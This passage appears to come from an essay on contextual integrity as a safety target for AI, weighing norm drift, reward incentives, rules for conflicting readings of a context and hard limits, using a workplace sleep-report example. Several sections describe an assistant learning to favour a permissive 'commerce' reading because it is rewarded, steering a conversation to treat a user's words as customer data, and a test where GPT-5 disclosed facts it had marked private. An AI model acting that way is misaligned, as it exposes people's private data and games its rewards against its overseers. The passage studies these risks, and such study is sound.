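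Tan and colleagues offer a more direct remedy. Their approach would let developers give more weight to the people a practice is most likely to harm or, in cases of serious disagreement, put all the weight on the person who objects most strongly. Developers could also grant a veto, as Tan and colleagues suggest for authors whose work an AI might copy. A veto for patients would end the doctors' custom as soon as one wife objected, but she would first have to find out about it.

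### When an AI makes the practice

Companies can change a norm by introducing a practice gradually until people expect it. An AI that millions of people consult could change one without anybody planning it.

According to Leibo and colleagues, norms depend on patterns of approval and disapproval, and chatbots already take part in these when they refuse a request, correct a user or judge someone's conduct. Those judgements will affect what the culture considers appropriate if enough people read them. A chatbot that says nothing about a user's racist jokes may also teach him that people tolerate them, and one that joins in may suggest that they are normal.

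Suppose personnel departments in thousands of firms use the same assistant, and it summarises employees' sleep figures each Monday on request. After a few years, personnel officers everywhere expect the summary, and managers plan shifts around it. Developers then train the next version on records of what offices ordinarily do. That version approves weekly sleep reports because they are standard practice, although the earlier version did much to make them standard.

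This can happen faster and on a larger scale than drift in court. A company that wants a lax rule has to win a case and wait for customs to adjust, but a developer can change an assistant's behaviour in every firm that uses it with one update. The developer can also reverse the update within days, and it can keep dated copies of the norms and models it started with. Few courts have such a clear record of what people used to expect. A mistake therefore need not be permanent if somebody checks for it before people have reorganised their lives around it.

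Leibo and colleagues suggest letting a system learn new norms continuously but delaying their use until they have passed safety tests. They were thinking partly of Tay, a chatbot that a coordinated group of users taught to speak offensively. A delay gives developers time to notice such a sudden attack. It does much less against slow change, because each month's norms look reasonable compared with last month's. The tests would have to compare new norms with a fixed early version to catch slow change, and someone would have to judge whether the differences were improvements.

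Physical boundaries such as skin drift less, because they don't move with public opinion. But small crossings can still build up, depending on how a developer totals them. Critch leaves open whether to combine leaks over time by taking the average, a weighted average or the maximum. Suppose one device leaks 1 unit of information a day for 100 days, and another leaks 100 units on one day and nothing on the rest. Both average 1 unit a day, so a limit on the average treats them alike. A maximum of 5 units a day would stop the second device but let the first leak indefinitely, which would permit the small, constant losses that Hartzog and colleagues call privacy nicks. To guard against both kinds of leak, a developer would need to limit both the daily maximum and the running total.

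### Why ambiguity is worse when a system earns rewards

Rule worried that careful, honest people could apply contextual integrity to the same facts and disagree. The more serious worry with an AI system is that training may lead it to favour one of the available answers because that answer is rewarded.

Suppose an assistant earns a reward of 1 for each report it sends and nothing for refusing. It can classify the sleep report as commerce or as health care, and only the first classification permits sending it. Training will tend to strengthen whatever reasoning ends with "commerce". This can happen even if nobody intends it and the assistant understands the word "patient".

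Penalties help less when the norm is in dispute. Suppose, using invented figures, that sending an improper report gains the sender 1 point and that an auditor checks 5% of reports. If she condemns every improper report she checks, a penalty above 20 points makes sending them a net loss on average. If the case is contested and she condemns only half of them, the penalty has to exceed 40. A disputed norm can therefore weaken a safeguard even when most people would prefer the cautious answer.

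One way to make an AI sensitive to context is to reward it differently in different contexts, perhaps letting the user select a mode. Tan and colleagues warn of a related danger, that this can give the AI an incentive to manipulate the context. An assistant that received more reward in its commercial mode could steer a conversation about insomnia towards buying a mattress, then treat what the user had said as customer data. Tan and colleagues think the approach may still be adequate for systems with a narrow enough job.

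Leibo and colleagues worry less about misunderstanding than earlier AI safety researchers did. A standard example was a cleaning robot that must throw away sweet wrappers but not mobile phones, and researchers feared that nobody could specify all the common sense this requires. Language models already have most of that common sense, and developers can tell one to act as a human caretaker would. This is a good reply to the fear that an AI won't know what people mean, but it is less helpful when people mean different things, or when the assistant has learned that one interpretation lets it finish the task.

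Developers do have an advantage over Rule's analysts. They can decide in advance what a system should do when careful people would disagree, then test whether it does so across thousands of cases. Human evaluators rarely commit to such a policy before they know whose request they are judging.

### Rules for conflicting readings

Here, a reading is one reasonable way to assign a flow of information to a context and apply that context's norms to it. The wellness app's weekly report has three readings. The health care reading forbids the report, the commercial reading permits it, and the employment reading forbids it for office clerks but arguably permits it for lorry drivers.

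An assistant could share information only when every plausible reading of the context permits it, or whenever at least one does. It could ask a person when readings conflict. Its developers could add fixed prohibitions that apply under every reading, such as a ban on sending an employer health measurements with names attached.

| Rule | Report on a clerk | Report on a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Every reading must permit it | Blocked | Blocked |
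| One permissive reading is enough | Sent | Sent |
| Ask a person if readings conflict | Person decides | Person decides |
| Fixed ban on named health measurements | Blocked | Blocked |

The rules can differ widely in how much they permit. Suppose, for illustration, that three readings each forbid 30% of all flows and that their verdicts are independent. About 34% of flows (0.7^3) are then permitted by all three readings, and about 97% (1 − 0.3^3) by at least one. The readings conflict over the difference, about 63% of flows, and under the third rule a person would have to decide all of those.

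Real readings are correlated, because a flow that alarms doctors usually alarms employees too. The next table assumes that all three readings give the same verdict on some flows and independent verdicts on the rest. Each reading still forbids 30% of flows.

| Flows with a shared verdict | Every reading permits | At least one permits | Readings conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 97% | 63% |
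| Half | 52% | 84% | 32% |
| All | 70% | 70% | 0% |

The choice of rule matters less when the readings agree more, but the number of readings also matters. With ten independent readings instead of three, all of them would permit a given flow less than 3% of the time, and at least one would permit it almost always. Under the strict rule, anyone who can get another restrictive reading accepted as plausible can therefore block more flows. Under the lenient rule, an app company only has to think of one new description of its business to get a flow permitted. The old dispute over what counts as a single context becomes a dispute over who may add to the list of readings.

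The lenient rule is a poor choice for any system rewarded for finishing tasks, because somebody will see almost any flow of data as a commercial transaction. The strict rule is safer against leaks but blocks flows that people are entitled to. It might stop an ambulance crew from learning about a patient's allergy if the crew counted as outsiders to her usual care under some reading.

Asking a person is a sensible compromise for many flows, but the assistant has to ask the right person. The personnel officer who requested the report will say yes. The employee may also say yes, because she doesn't want to seem difficult. Anyone who has to rule on 63% of all flows, or even 32%, will soon approve them without reading them.

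Tan and colleagues offer some help with choosing whom to ask. They argue that disagreement matters little when a system hardly affects outsiders, since each party can then run its own AI, but becomes dangerous when one side can seriously harm the other. By that test, the personnel department should not decide alone, because the harm from the report falls on employees. Giving clerks a veto seems reasonable, but giving drivers one is harder to defend, because a tired driver also endangers other people on the road, whom nobody has consulted.

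Where a fixed prohibition applies, nobody has to settle the questions these objections raise. Leibo and colleagues think explicit rules work best for broad categories and badly for fine details that depend on context. By that reasoning, explicit rules are better suited to banning named health measurements than to setting out a full code of office etiquette. A haulage firm would lose little under such a ban, because it could still learn whether a driver was fit for work without seeing the measurements, as in occupational medicine.

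For the wellness app, the best arrangement probably combines these rules. The fixed ban would apply first. The assistant would then send what every reading permits, such as the number of employees who use the app, and refuse what every reading forbids. It would refer cases where the readings conflict to someone other than the person who wants the data, and the employees would be represented in the decision. There should be few enough of these cases for people to consider each one. A group of people would still have to agree on the ban and on the list of plausible readings, since neither a Markov blanket nor a survey can settle these for them.

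### Norms that start a review and norms that stop an action

In contextual integrity, a broken norm starts an inquiry. Someone writing a safety target may instead want a hard limit that the AI must not cross, whatever the justification. Dalrymple's box is close to this, because developers would discard any plan that failed the criteria. The objections have different consequences for a norm that starts an inquiry than for a hard limit.

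If breaking a norm only triggers a review, a badly drawn boundary usually just delays a harmless flow until someone approves it, although it can also let a harmful flow go unreviewed. If the norm is a hard limit, the same mistake blocks the harmless flow. How contexts are individuated therefore matters much more for hard limits, and a developer has good reason to confine them to boundaries that every sensible model would draw in about the same place.

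The presumption for established norms is also easier to accept when it can be overturned. A reviewer who hears the employee's case can order the employer to hand over her sleep figures. If a hard limit protects the employer's database, she has nobody to persuade. Reform has often depended on people who broke a rule before they could prove it was unjust, and a system that made breaking it impossible would prevent this. Hard limits on killing people raise this worry far less.

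Drift is a reason to prefer hard limits, because reviewers get used to what they see every week, and the hundredth sleep report looks less alarming than the first. A ban on named measurements stays the same until someone deliberately changes it, and others can notice that change and object. Such a ban also leaves less room for the most permissive reading, at least if it uses plain terms like "named" and "employer". Some judgement is still needed. If the app company replaces each name with a staff number, somebody has to decide whether the ban still applies.

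Formal verification does not change this. A developer might one day prove that a plan never crosses the boundaries in a specification, but the value of the proof would depend on which boundaries the specification included. If it left out the employee's information, a plan to send that information to her manager every Monday would pass.

A system also has to obey the limit. In the *CIMemories* tests, GPT-5 revealed many facts that it had itself consistently marked as inappropriate to share, so clear norms do not ensure that a system will follow them. Writing a hard limit into an assistant's instructions is therefore a weak way to enforce it. An employer that did not want its assistant to pass on anyone's sleep figures would do better never to give it access to them.
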